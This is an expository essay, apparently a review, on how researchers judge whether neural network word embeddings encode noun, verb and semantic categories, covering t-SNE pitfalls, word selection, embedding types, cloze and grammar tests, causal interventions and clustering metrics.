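The advice against squaring cosine distance makes sense because, for vectors of length 1, 1 − cos(u, v) is already half the squared Euclidean distance. Squaring it again gives distant words less weight relative to near ones, but the order of the neighbours stays the same and the perplexity setting limits the effect. Suppose a word has three neighbours at cosine distances of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, and the perplexity is 2. Their neighbour probabilities are 73%, 23% and 4% without the extra squaring, and 71%, 26% and 3% with it.

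The extra squaring has almost no effect if all the cosine distances are close to 1, as they are for random vectors with many dimensions. It roughly doubles the differences between the distances, and the search for the width of the bell curve cancels the doubling. The squaring is therefore unlikely to explain the groups on the child-speech maps, but it could shift some words on a map that includes both very similar and very different words.

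When a user selects cosine distance, scikit-learn still calculates the default PCA starting layout for t-SNE from the original vectors, including their lengths. Word frequency can therefore influence where whole groups end up on the map, even though cosine distance ignores length. The PCA start is not available if the user supplies a precomputed table of cosine distances.

Researchers can avoid both problems by dividing every vector by its length and then running t-SNE with Euclidean distance. The squared distances then equal 2[1 − cos(u, v)], and the starting layout no longer depends on the original lengths.

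## How the choice of words and vectors changes the clusters

After choosing a distance, a researcher has to decide which words to plot and which of the network's vectors to use for each word. Either decision can make the same network look more or less orderly.

### How Wang and colleagues chose their words

To choose words for the child-speech maps, Wang and colleagues sorted the vocabulary by frequency and went down the list, assigning each word to a category by hand. When necessary, they checked how the parents had used a word. They stopped at words that occurred 24 times in the training text because time was limited.

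They left out words that are unusual in their category, such as *marmite*, which was the name of one of the family's cats. They also left out words that name a category, such as *animals*, and ambiguous words, such as *chicken* (an animal or a food) and *painting* (a noun or a verb). They removed verbs that can occur with or without an object, such as *want*, *see* and *get*, as well as *give*, *put*, forms of *be* and modal verbs.

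It makes sense to start with unambiguous words when testing whether a network can distinguish animals from food at all. If parents talk about both chickens on a farm and chicken for dinner, training pulls the word's single embedding towards both the animals and the foods. A position between the two groups would then be correct, but on a plot it would look as if the network had failed to separate them.

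Some of the choices are debatable. *Something* counts as a noun. *Show* counts as an ordinary transitive verb, although it takes two objects, as *give* does, in one of the parents' sentences, "can you show me the eggs?" For their cloze test, Wang and colleagues used a rule that other researchers could repeat more easily. They kept a noun or verb if a tagging program gave at least 90% of its occurrences the same part of speech. This left 1,439 words, about 30 times as many as on the map.

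### Dropping categories that do not cluster

Wang and colleagues dropped five noun categories: sounds, people, outdoor things, furniture and rooms, and games and routines. In the article, they explain that they excluded categories with fewer than six unambiguous words. In the appendix, they add that some categories did not form coherent structures. The appendix's sample of excluded words has only three for games and routines, but between 7 and 11 for each of the other four categories. Some of these are names or ambiguous words, but a shortage of words probably doesn't explain all four exclusions.

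The appendix doesn't explain how the researchers judged coherence. If they judged it by the words' meanings, their reason is fair, since *sand*, *sun* and *flower* have little in common except that they are found outdoors. But the reasoning is circular if they used the vectors, because the plot is meant to show whether the network groups nouns by category, and they would have removed the categories it didn't group.

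Suppose a network had learned nothing about the 13 categories, and their cohesion gaps (Frank and colleagues' measure) ranged by chance from −0.12 to 0.12 in equal steps. The average would be 0, but the eight highest would average 0.05. A researcher who plotted only those eight would see some grouping where there was none overall. Such selection is unlikely to explain groups as compact as the LSTM's body parts and clothing, but because of it readers can't tell what share of the categories the network learned.

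Qin and colleagues used the same eight categories for all their networks. This choice didn't depend on the vectors learned from speech addressed to Sarah and Ellie, the two children Wang's group had not studied, so the groups on the maps of those vectors are better evidence. But nobody has plotted the five dropped categories for any of the three children.

### Clear cases and the whole vocabulary

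The 48 words on each map are about 2% of the vocabulary. The maps are evidence that the embeddings separate nouns from verbs, and some kinds of noun from others, when the words are frequent and unambiguous. They don't show that the whole vocabulary is divided this way.

Wang and colleagues' appendix includes a harder test with 12 nouns, 12 verbs, 12 adjectives and 12 adverbs, which brings back *want*, *see* and *get* as plain verbs. In the LSTM's tree, 11 of the 12 verbs are among the first 13 leaves, interrupted only by *just* and *still*. The other verb, *let*, is between *then* and *here*. Ten of the nouns form an unbroken run. Adjectives and adverbs are less separate, with *so*, *very* and *pretty* between *red* and *little*. The division between nouns and verbs therefore doesn't depend on leaving out verbs like *want*. But the plot uses one colour for all verbs, so we can't tell from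 it whether the division between transitive and intransitive verbs would also survive.

The whole-vocabulary maps by Qin and colleagues show much the same, with more overlap between adjectives and adverbs than between nouns and verbs. In the text, Qin and colleagues describe the adjective and adverb clusters as still discernible, but in the caption they describe the two classes as mostly clustered together.

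Part of the overlap comes from the language itself. *Pretty*, for example, is an adjective in *a pretty flower* and an adverb in *pretty big*. In *Semantic Space of Parts of Speech*, Milička, Kraus and colleagues (2026) mapped the 10,000 most frequent word forms in each of five European languages. In English, they found many words between the nouns and the verbs, including *laugh*, *quote*, *care* and *-ing* forms such as *mixing*. They also argue that parts of speech have fuzzy boundaries and that the exact dividing lines often reflect arbitrary decisions in annotation manuals. Even a perfect learner would therefore not produce completely separate groups.

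### What labels and colours add

Milička and colleagues plotted the values of three units in a small neural network instead of using t-SNE. They trained the network to predict a word's part of speech from its word2vec embedding, with all the information passing through a layer of those three units. The part-of-speech labels determined which features of the vectors appear in the plot, so clear groups don't show that parts of speech are the vectors' main content, and the same is true of a t-SNE map. The overlap between English nouns and verbs is more informative, because it remains even though the network was trained to separate them.

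Milička and colleagues divided the words of each language into two halves and trained one network on each half. The two Finnish maps differed considerably. The researchers suggest that this may be because the verb for "to be" and the negative verb, which are both very common, were in the same half.

t-SNE doesn't use labels, but the colours on a map still guide the reader. In an evenly filled cloud with nouns on the left and verbs on the right, readers will see two groups if the points are red and blue, and one if they are all grey. The colours correctly show that the two classes occupy different regions, but they can also suggest a gap that isn't there. A grey copy of the map would make this easy to check.

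*Polish phonology and morphology through the lens of distributional semantics* shows the same t-SNE map twice, coloured first by six parts of speech and then by 14. The paper describes more distinct clusters of verbs and participles in the second version, although none of the points had moved. The classes are real in this case, since a classifier identified the six parts of speech with 96% accuracy, and verbs and participles with more than 98%. Many of its errors were between nouns and gerunds, which also overlap on the map.

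Colours can also hide ambiguity. Milička and colleagues coloured each word by its most frequent part of speech, so a word that is a noun 51% of the time gets the same colour as one that is always a noun.

### Word forms and topics that look like categories

A group on a map may match a category and still have another explanation. The 12 intransitive verbs on the first child-speech map are forms of only six verbs. Half are forms of *go*: *go*, *goes*, *going*, *gone*, *went* and *gon*, which is apparently the first part of *gonna*. The others are forms of *come*, *walk*, *sit*, *stand* and *work*. All six verbs except *work* describe movement or posture, and none of the 12 transitive forms does so in the same way. The apparent group of intransitive verbs could therefore be a group of words about moving around. A better test would include intransitive verbs with other meanings, such as *sleep*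 and *cry*, if they are frequent enough.

The 48 nouns on the second map include seven singular-plural pairs, such as *egg* and *eggs*. Body parts are the only category that forms an unbroken run in both the LSTM and CBOW trees, but its six words (*hand*, *hands*, *foot*, *feet*, *mouth* and *head*) are forms of only four nouns. Placing *hand* near *hands* is weaker evidence of a learned category than placing *hand* near *mouth*.

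Large models have similar complications. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* uses the same two RoBERTa clusters as examples of adverbs and of words ending in *-ly*. RoBERTa receives a word that has its own embedding as an arbitrary number, not as a series of letters, so the ending can affect the embedding only indirectly, mainly through the contexts in which such words occur. The clusters may still represent something narrower than "adverb". It would help to know which clusters contain *soon*, an adverb without the ending, and *friendly*, an adjective with it.

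Two other clusters in the same study consist of first names. Both have *John* and *Michael* among their most central members, because RoBERTa has different embeddings for a name with and without a space before it. Colour words also appear in two clusters, one with capitalised words such as *Blue* and *Green* and the other with lowercase words such as *orange* and *purple*.

### Input and output embeddings

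Wang and colleagues' LSTM has tied embeddings, meaning that each word has the same vector for input and output. Their CBOW model has separate input and output embeddings for each word, and the appendix doesn't specify which it plots. The plots of the two networks may therefore differ partly because they show different kinds of embedding.

According to *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016), two words should have similar input embeddings if the network should react to them in the same way, and similar output embeddings if they are interchangeable as predictions. For example, *egg* and *ant* can both follow *an*, and the LSTM predicted both after *that's an*. *Banana* can't follow *an*, but the words that come after *egg* are probably more like those that come after *banana* than those that come after *ant*. Output embeddings should therefore bring *egg* somewhat closer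 to *ant*, and input embeddings should bring it closer to *banana*.

When the input and output embeddings are tied, the output side seems to dominate. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of OLMo-1B, one with tied embeddings and one with separate ones. Two models arrange their dimensions differently, so the researchers first found the linear transformation that best matched one set of embeddings to the other. After alignment, the tied embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the separate output embeddings and 0.53 with the separate input embeddings. The separate input and output embeddings had a similarity of only 0.57 with each other.

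This is because the tied embeddings got most of their early training signal from the output side, about 70% of it, as Lopardo and colleagues found. When they multiplied the input-side signal by five, the embeddings became slightly more like input embeddings and less like output embeddings. The two versions of OLMo-1B were trained on different versions of the data, and they had only one run of each, but they found the same pattern in other models.

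If this also holds for the much smaller LSTM, its map mainly shows which words the network predicts in the same places. That may make nouns and verbs look more distinct, since Redington and colleagues found that the words before a word are generally more informative about its category than the words after it.

GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa use the same (tied) embeddings for input and output, while Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 have separate ones, so maps of input embeddings don't show quite the same thing for the two groups. Separate input embeddings also change slowly during training. After 20,000 steps, OLMo-1B's input embeddings still had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with their random starting values, compared with 0.56 for its output embeddings. Weak clusters in a model's input embeddings are therefore not good evidence that the model has failed to learn the categories.

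### Averages hide the spread

Some researchers average vectors before plotting or interpreting them. Averaging the hidden states of one word can create clusters even in an untrained network, as Plate warned. Averaging over a whole category causes a different problem by removing the variation among its members.

Suppose every word has a vector of 100 numbers, which is the sum of a part of length 0.3 shared by all words in its category and a part of length 1 in its own random direction. Two nouns are then typically 1.41 apart, and a noun and a verb 1.48 apart, which gives a silhouette score of only 0.04. If we average the vectors of 100 nouns, their individual parts largely cancel, leaving a length of about 0.1. The average of 100 nouns is then 0.45 from the average of 100 verbs, but only 0.14 from the average of 100 other nouns. A plot of the averages would show widely separated categories,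 although individual nouns are hardly closer to one another than to verbs.

*Towards Using Diachronic Distributed Word Representations as Models of Lexical Development*, the 2021 study of children's speech, uses the average vector of each category as its centre. The paper describes the nouns and verbs on its map at 36 months as almost linearly separable, meaning that a straight line would nearly divide them. It also tests individual words, counting two words as members of the same category if their cosine is above a threshold. The score is the average of the success rates for same-category and different-category pairs, so guessing would give 0.5. Even with the best possible threshold, the highest scores were 0.59 for syntactic categories and 0.67 for semantic ones.

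These results are compatible. In the example with 100 numbers per word, the same test would give about 0.66, yet a flat boundary halfway between the two averages would put about 98% of the words on the correct side. Differences that are barely noticeable between two words can add up to a reliable difference between two classes. But the averages alone don't show how scattered the words are.

### The vector of a word in large language models

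Unlike the networks trained on child speech, most large language models split less common words into pieces and have an embedding for each piece. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of *northeastern*, which Llama 2 splits into *n*, *ort*, *he* and *astern*. None of these pieces means "north" or "east". Llama 2 also splits *Hawaii* into two pieces and *hawaii* into four.

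A word split into several pieces has no input embedding of its own. A researcher could average the embeddings of its pieces, but the average may have little to do with the word's meaning. Plotting only words that consist of one piece avoids this problem but favours common words, much as the frequency cut-off did for the child-speech maps.

Another option is to use the hidden state at the last piece, where the model has read the whole word. According to *From Tokens to Words* (2024), models combine the pieces into a representation of the whole word at this point, mostly in their early layers. However, for 23% of the words split into several pieces, the researchers could never recover the word from these hidden states.

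Hidden states also give each occurrence of a word its own vector. *The realization of tones in spontaneous spoken Taiwan Mandarin* (2025) includes a t-SNE map of such vectors from a Mandarin version of GPT-2, with an outline around the occurrences of each word. Some words with related meanings have neighbouring clusters, and some clusters have outliers. Each cluster on this map represents a single word rather than a category. With a separate vector for each occurrence, ambiguous words no longer need to be left out, because the noun *play* and the verb *play* can appear in different places.

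The researcher then has to choose which layer's vectors to map. In the t-SNE maps in *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, sentence patterns overlap in the early layers and form separate clusters in the middle layers, and the clusters change little after that. A researcher who mapped only an early layer could conclude that BERT doesn't distinguish the patterns.

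In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of vector matters for semantic categories. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s, so nobody had picked the words to suit a language model. They clustered the vectors of more than 40 models and scored how well the clusters matched the human categories, with 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Input embeddings scored about 0.45 on average. Hidden states scored about 0.55, but only in the best layer of each model, so part of this improvement may come from choosing among many layers.

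The older word2vec and GloVe embeddings scored nearly as well as the best layers of many newer models. Shani and colleagues also tested whether the vectors reflect how typical an item is of its category (a robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a bat). For most models, the correlation with people's ratings was below 0.2. The models' clusters broadly match the human categories, but a word's position within a cluster is a poor guide to how typical people consider it.

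## Whether the network uses the categories

Even if training produced the clusters, the network's predictions may not depend on them. This problem led Wang and colleagues to add a cloze (gap-filling) test to their plots. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (Linzen and Baroni, 2020) gives an example from McCoy and colleagues, who trained networks to turn statements into questions. The statement *your zebras that don't dance do chuckle* should become *do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?*, with *do* moved to the front. A network could instead learn to move whichever auxiliary verb comes first, here *don't*. McCoy and colleagues trained small separate models to identify the two auxiliaries from the networks' vectors. These models recovered both with high accuracy, whichever rule a network's answers followed, so the vectors contained information that didn't determine the answers.

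### The cloze test

Wang and colleagues made the gaps in utterances they had kept out of the training text. A tagging program identified the nouns and verbs, and the researchers removed one at a time, as in *we should ___ on some lights*. They discarded very short items and any that also occurred in the training text. This left 2,412 gaps, 848 for nouns and 1,564 (65%) for verbs.

They filled each gap with each of 1,439 words (1,040 nouns and 399 verbs) and calculated the probability that the network assigned to the whole utterance. The LSTM processes words only from left to right, but scoring the whole utterance also takes into account the words after the gap. The researchers then scaled the scores to add up to 1, to compare the total for the nouns with the total for the verbs.

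The LSTM favoured the right class in 97.96% of the gaps and CBOW in 91.20%. Always answering "verb" would be right in 65% of them. A network that gave every word the same score would always answer "noun", because nouns make up 72% of the candidates, and would be right in 35% of the gaps.

Some of the removed words were unusual nouns or verbs, such as forms of *be*. Excluding these words left 1,682 gaps, 53% of them for verbs, and hardly changed the scores, which were 97.44% for the LSTM and 90.35% for CBOW. Qin and colleagues ran the same test on their networks and report scores between 92% and 98% for every combination of network and text they list.

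### What one word on each side can do

CBOW's score is more informative because its window covers only one word on each side of the gap. In *we should ___ on some lights*, its only input is *should* and *on*. Its top prediction was *put*, at 48%, followed by *lid* at 31%, then *go*, *sit* and *come*. The verbs together still outweigh *lid*, so the test would count this as correct.

The LSTM's longer context helps it predict words that fit the meaning of the sentence. For the gap in *there's a kitty looking at a ___*, its top predictions were *kitty* and *mouse*, while CBOW's were *lot* and *bit*. All four are nouns, so the test doesn't distinguish between them. The LSTM also tends to copy words from earlier in the utterance, so *kitty* isn't good evidence that it was predicting an animal.

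A network could get a high score without treating nouns or verbs as a class. For example, a table that records, separately for each word, which words have occurred beside it would favour nouns after *the*, because nearly all the words recorded there, such as *ball* and *kitty*, would be nouns. Nothing in the table connects one noun with another. A few common words can also decide the result. In the example with the lights, *put* alone received 91% of the LSTM's total, so the answer would be correct whatever the network had learned about the other 398 verbs.

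### Grammar tests

Wang and colleagues also used Zorro, a collection of sentence pairs by Huebner and colleagues in which only one sentence is grammatical, such as *I saw this toy* and *I saw this toys*. The network passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing gives 50%. Only 403 of Zorro's 646 words were in the networks' vocabulary, so the researchers removed pairs with unknown words, which left 15 of the 23 tests.

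Wang and colleagues report that the LSTM scored 67.7% and CBOW 61.1% on determiner-noun agreement, as in the example, but the LSTM scored 55.7% on subject-verb agreement. In the subject-verb pairs, other words often separate the subject from the verb, and the researchers suggest that one child's input may contain too few clues to such long-distance agreement.

Qin and colleagues rebuilt the collection from words that all five of their texts contain, which restored all 23 tests, with 2,000 pairs each. The networks trained on a single child's input averaged between 64% and 70% on these tests. The networks trained on Wikipedia averaged between 57% and 62%, although they got at least 92% on the cloze test. A network can therefore distinguish nouns from verbs very accurately and have clear clusters, yet do poorly on grammar.

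However, the low scores don't show that the noun cluster is useless. Agreement depends on whether a noun is singular or plural, and a network can identify *toys* as a noun without representing that it is plural.

High scores can also be misleading. On a test of expressions such as *more than* and *at least*, a model that used only the frequency of each word got every pair right. It multiplied the probabilities of the single words, so *more than* scored higher than *at least* because *least* is so rare. *More than* also happened to be the correct choice every time. Wang and colleagues compared their networks with such simple models for this reason.

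### Why good answers and clear clusters may be unconnected

Wang and colleagues conclude that the categories help to shape the networks' behaviour. Their tests show that the networks have clusters and behave fairly well, but training on the text could have produced each separately. CBOW's clusters of nouns and verbs look about as clear as the LSTM's, yet CBOW made more than four times as many errors on the cloze test, so the clarity of the clusters evidently doesn't determine the score.

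The LSTM's output formula shows more exactly what is missing. A word's score is h · e(w) + b(w), where h is the hidden state and e(w) the word's embedding. Let c be the average embedding of all the nouns, and let a(w) be whatever distinguishes a particular noun from that average. Then

score(w) = h · c + h · a(w) + b(w)

The term h · c is the same for every noun. If it rises by 3 after *the* while the corresponding term for verbs doesn't change, the odds of any noun against any verb go up by a factor of about 20. The network is then using what the nouns have in common, which is also what brings them together on a map.

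But the cloze test adds up probabilities, so a large h · a(w) for a few common nouns can produce a high total even if h · c never changes. A researcher could distinguish a high total caused by h · a(w) from one caused by h · c by averaging the scores of all the nouns before converting them into probabilities, because the individual parts a(w) cancel in the average.

A direct test of whether the network uses the categories must change the vectors and measure the effect on the predictions. Researchers have done this by adding new words to a trained model and by removing or altering information about categories.

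### Teaching a model new words

In *Testing for Grammatical Category Abstraction in Neural Language Models*, Kim and Smolensky (2021) adapted an experiment with infants to test BERT, and Misra and Kim built on their version. Kim and Smolensky taught BERT one new word in a noun position, as in *A ___ needs two people*, and another in a verb position, as in *She ___ at the group*. Then they gave it unrelated sentences with gaps, such as *The colonel ___ us to a hotel*, and checked which of the two new words it assigned the higher probability.

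The model can't solve this task by memorizing which known words occur next to each other, because it has seen each new word in only one sentence. It has to connect the new word with what it has learned about other words. Elman's test with the invented word *zog* was less demanding, because he checked only where the word's hidden states fell in the tree, not what the network predicted.

BERT correctly distinguished nouns from verbs 88.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It did worst at distinguishing adverbs from nouns (67.3%) and from adjectives (71.2%). It also needed an average of 51 passes through the two sentences to learn, whereas people can often identify a new word's class from one example.

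Kim and Smolensky consider success on this test necessary for abstract categories but not sufficient, because the new noun might have become a near copy of one known noun. They suggested checking whether a whole region of embeddings works equally well. Misra and Kim later did so by giving BERT new words whose embeddings were random points in each category's region.

Some of those random points did better than the trained words. Misra and Kim report 89% for nouns against adverbs and 93% for adjectives against adverbs. (For adjectives against verbs, the trained words did better, at 87% compared with 70%.) Kim and Smolensky's weak results for adverbs may therefore be due more to the difficulty of learning from a single sentence than to a missing category in BERT.

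Misra and Kim took their points from a two-dimensional PCA map, so the new embeddings differed from one another only along the map's two directions. Those two directions were enough to make BERT treat a word as a noun or a verb much of the time. The same experiment isn't possible with an ordinary t-SNE map, because t-SNE has no formula for converting a position on the map back into an embedding.

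### New words learned from pictures

The words around a new word in its training sentence may still reveal its category. To avoid this, Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, taught pairs of new nouns, one singular and one plural, to two versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that processes images and text. The nouns in each pair had identical captions, such as *Look at the ___*, but their pictures showed either one imaginary creature or several. For comparison, the researchers taught other new nouns from text in which the verb or determiner showed whether the noun was singular or plural.

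The models then had to choose between singular and plural verbs in new sentences. After both kinds of training, they did better than chance, even with up to three other nouns between the subject and the verb. They did not do as well as with real nouns. In the smaller model, the embeddings of the new singular words had moved towards those of 500 real singular nouns, and the embeddings of the new plural words had moved towards those of the real plurals. Words learned from pictures moved about twice as far as words learned from text.

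Studdiford and Misra also intervened on the models' hidden states. Before adding any new words, they used real nouns to find the parts of these states that control the choice of verb. In one method, they found a single direction, took its value from a sentence with a plural subject, and put that value into a sentence with a singular subject, which made the plural verb more likely. The same interventions worked on the new nouns, with no significant difference between those learned from text and those learned from pictures.

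This study links a word's position among the embeddings to the model's behaviour and the mechanism behind that behaviour. It covers only grammatical number in English, so it doesn't directly test the division between nouns and verbs, and it examines only two models from one family.

### Removing the category

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, took the opposite approach and removed information about parts of speech from BERT. They trained a linear classifier to identify a word's part of speech from its hidden state. This classifier relies on certain directions, and they erased each such direction w from every hidden state h:

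h′ = h − [(h · w) / (w · w)] w

Erasing a direction w from a vector leaves a vector with no component along w. For example, erasing (1, 0) turns (3, 4) into (0, 4). The researchers then trained a new classifier on what was left, erased its directions too, and continued until a classifier could do no better than always guessing the most common class. If BERT's word predictions get worse after the erasure, the erased information probably mattered to them.

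Removing any directions may lower accuracy, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In a second control, they gave BERT back the correct part-of-speech labels and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing labels can explain the drop.

BERT normally predicts a hidden word correctly 57.0% of the time. Without information about 12 broad parts of speech, its accuracy fell to 33.3%, compared with 54.6% after random removal. With the labels restored, it rose to 66.5%. BERT's predictions therefore seem to depend on parts of speech, but much more for some words than for others, as these percentages of correct predictions show:

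| Hidden word | Original | Random directions removed | Part of speech removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 42.9 | 38.9 | 34.3 |
| Verb | 46.7 | 44.9 | 35.0 |
| Determiner | 82.3 | 83.5 | 16.6 |
| Conjunction | 78.0 | 72.9 | 4.3 |

Removing the part of speech lowered accuracy on nouns by less than five points more than removing random directions did. When Elazar and colleagues erased only the distinction between nouns and all other words, BERT's overall accuracy fell from 57.0% to 55.8%, just below the range of 56.1% to 56.5% for random removal. The division that stands out most on the maps seems to matter little for finding the exact word. Information that a word is a noun doesn't help BERT choose among thousands of nouns.

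Part of speech matters more for keeping grammatical words apart from nouns and verbs. For 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before part-of-speech information was removed and 3,982 times afterwards. In one case, its prediction changed from *and* to *rotate*.

Elazar and colleagues also found an example of the problem that Linzen and Baroni describe. When BERT could see the word itself, a classifier could tell from the final hidden state whether the word began a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Removing this information from the final hidden state didn't reduce BERT's accuracy, though BERT may have used it in earlier layers.

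### Less destructive ways to remove it

Erasing one direction after another can remove far more than the intended category. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the experiment with two more targeted methods. Mean projection erases only one direction per class, the one from the average vector of the other words to the average vector of that class. LEACE removes everything that a linear classifier could use to identify the class, while changing the vectors as little as possible.

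They report results for BERT with the word itself visible, which makes prediction much easier. The original accuracy was 94.1%, and removing the 12 parts of speech reduced it as follows:

| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elazar and colleagues | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| The same method, repeated | 240 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 12 | 86.9 | 94.1 |
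| LEACE | 12 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

Removing the information with the newer methods lowered performance by about four to seven points instead of 32. In the repeated experiment, the original method also failed its control on two other properties (a finer set of 45 parts of speech, and grammatical relations), because removing random directions hurt performance more than removing the target information did. With mean projection and LEACE, removing the target information always hurt performance more than removing random directions.

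Part of speech still affects BERT's predictions, but probably less than the first study suggested, and the effect is again mostly on grammatical words. The two newer methods, mean projection and LEACE, each lowered accuracy by 68 points for determiners, and neither lowered it for verbs. For nouns, mean projection lowered accuracy by about five points and LEACE did not lower it. These results seem to come from a small sample, since the percentages are consistent with about 117 nouns, 52 verbs and 34 determiners.

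A similar test would suit the LSTM by Wang and colleagues. Erasing a direction from its hidden state changes its output scores in exactly the same way as erasing that direction from every embedding. A researcher could erase the direction from the average verb to the average noun, redraw the map and repeat the cloze test. If the cloze score stayed near 98%, the network could choose between nouns and verbs without that difference. If the score fell much further than after erasing a random direction, the difference that helps to form the two clusters would also be affecting the predictions.

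### Altering the category in large language models

Newer experiments change a property's value instead of erasing it. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) studied a finer distinction among verbs, whether a verb favours the pattern *give her a book* or *give a book to her*. They averaged hidden states from the language model Llama 2 after it had processed several sentences with the same verb and pattern. Adding this average to the model's hidden state in a new sentence made the model favour the same pattern.

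The averages also encoded each verb's own preference. The more strongly a verb favoured the pattern with *to*, the more its vector pushed the model towards that pattern. Zhou and colleagues found the direction that encodes this preference and reversed each verb's value along it, which reversed the relationship. When they gave all 22 verbs the same value, the differences between the verbs almost disappeared. The model therefore responds to how strong a verb's preference is, and not only to a fixed division into classes.

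The study also shows that a successful alteration doesn't prove that a model normally uses the altered information, because it may only show that the model can respond to it. The vectors contained information about how unexpected a pattern was for its verb, and altering that information changed the model's choices. But the unaltered vectors didn't produce the stronger effect that unexpected patterns have when the model processes the full text. The evidence from Misra and Kim's random points has the same limitation, so the best evidence combines altering information with removing it.

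When altering a network's hidden states fails to change its behaviour, the result is also hard to interpret. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a model's hidden states predicted fairly well how strongly it favoured one action over others. But pushing them in a chosen direction produced the intended action in only 3.6% of cases, the same as for a random direction. The paper warns that the information may still matter, since the experiment changed only certain layers and directions.

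There is less evidence that networks use semantic categories. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) describes groups of internal features for particular concepts, such as China, and for relations, such as a country's language. Changing the active groups made a model answer with Nigeria's language instead of China's, though the method failed more often when the task was to change the form of a verb. This shows that a model uses information about individual concepts, but not that it uses a category such as "country" or "animal".

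The cloze test doesn't show whether the child-speech networks use semantic categories, because it only compares nouns with verbs. To test this, researchers could train a network on a new word in *the ___ is eating*, then check whether it gives that word a higher probability than a new clothing word in other sentences about animals. Repeating the test after erasing the difference between animals and clothing from the embeddings would show whether the result depends on the clusters on the map.

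## How to measure category structure without relying on the eye

A researcher can calculate, without drawing a picture, how well categories such as "noun" or "animal" fit the word vectors. The silhouette score does this, and several other scores measure slightly different things. Each score needs to be compared with its chance level, because some words will match their categories even if the network has learned nothing.

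### Counting neighbours from the same category

The simplest measure is *neighbour accuracy*. For each word, the researcher finds the k words with the most similar vectors and calculates what share of them belong to the word's own category:

neighbour accuracy = average over all words of (neighbours in the same category) / k

Wang and colleagues mapped 48 nouns, six from each of eight semantic categories. If the vectors were unrelated to the categories, each neighbour of a word would be equally likely to be any of the other 47 words. Five of those share the word's category, so the chance level is 5/47, or 10.6%. For the map of 24 nouns and 24 verbs, it is 23/47, or 48.9%. If 45% of neighbours shared their word's category, that would be far above chance on the first map but slightly below it on the second.

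In the larger set from the cloze test, with 1,040 nouns and 399 verbs, chance is 72% for a noun and 28% for a verb, or 60% averaged over all the words. Averaging the nouns and verbs separately, then averaging the two results, brings chance back to 50%.

Neighbour accuracy can be high simply because forms of the same word are close together. If each of the 14 nouns in the seven singular-plural pairs, such as *egg* and *eggs*, had its partner as its nearest neighbour and the other 34 were at chance, the score at k = 1 would be 37%, even though the network would not have grouped any two different nouns. Ignoring other forms of the same word when listing neighbours avoids this problem.

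The measure also uses only the order of the distances, so, like a t-SNE map, it can't show how different two categories are.

### Comparing average similarities

The cohesion gap, which Frank and colleagues used for their ten noun categories, does account for the size of the difference. If nouns have an average cosine of 0.30 with one another and 0.10 with verbs, their gap is 0.20.

The chance level of the gap is 0. With random vectors of 512 numbers, the gap for a six-word category among 48 words typically deviates from 0 by only about 0.01. But a single close pair can easily produce a larger gap. If *egg* and *eggs* have a cosine of 0.9 and all other cosines are 0, the gap for their six-word category is 0.06.

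Gaps from two networks are hard to compare, because a component shared by all of a network's vectors can shrink every gap without changing which words are neighbours. Dividing each gap by its typical deviation when the labels are shuffled solves this, because the shared component shrinks both by the same factor.

### Scoring clusters found without labels

Neighbour accuracy and the cohesion gap start from the researcher's categories. Researchers can instead let an algorithm such as k-means divide the words into clusters, then check how well the clusters match the categories. This is a harder test, since the algorithm may find another division, such as singular versus plural, that is stronger in the vectors.

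*Purity* is the share of words that belong to the most common category in their cluster:

purity = (1/n) × sum over clusters of (number of words from the cluster's most common category)

It says nothing about whether a category is split among many clusters. Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, therefore proposed combining two scores based on entropy, H:

homogeneity h = 1 − H(category | cluster) / H(category)

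completeness c = 1 − H(cluster | category) / H(cluster)

V = 2hc / (h + c)

H(category | cluster) is the uncertainty that remains about a word's category once we know its cluster. Homogeneity is 1 if every cluster contains words from only one category, and completeness is 1 if all the words in each category are in the same cluster.

Neither purity nor V has a chance level of 0. The table shows the average scores when someone divides the 48 nouns into clusters at random:

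| Random clusters | Purity | V-measure |
|---|---|---|
| 8 clusters of six words | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 24 clusters of two words | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 48 clusters of one word | 1.00 | 0.70 |

V is biased toward large numbers of clusters, although Rosenberg and Hirschberg presented it as comparable across any number. Reichart and Rappoport (2009), in *The NVI Clustering Evaluation Measure*, give an example with 100 items in ten classes. A good clustering, with seven of every ten items in the right place, had a V of 0.587, while one with every item in its own cluster had a V of 0.667. All 30 graduates they asked preferred the good clustering. Their alternative, NVI, divides the sum of the two conditional entropies by H(category), so lower is better. It ranks the two clusterings correctly, with 0.81 for the good one and 1 for the other.

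A simpler safeguard is to fix the number of clusters in advance to match the number of categories, then compare the result with random clusters of the same sizes, as Redington and colleagues did for their word counts.

### Classifiers and control tasks

A trained classifier, often called a *probe*, can find a category that depends on only a few directions in the vectors. A linear probe calculates a score for each category from a word's vector v,

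scores = A v + b

and chooses the highest. Training adjusts the numbers in A and b. The chance level is the share of the largest category, so 50% for 24 nouns and 24 verbs and 12.5% for eight equal categories.

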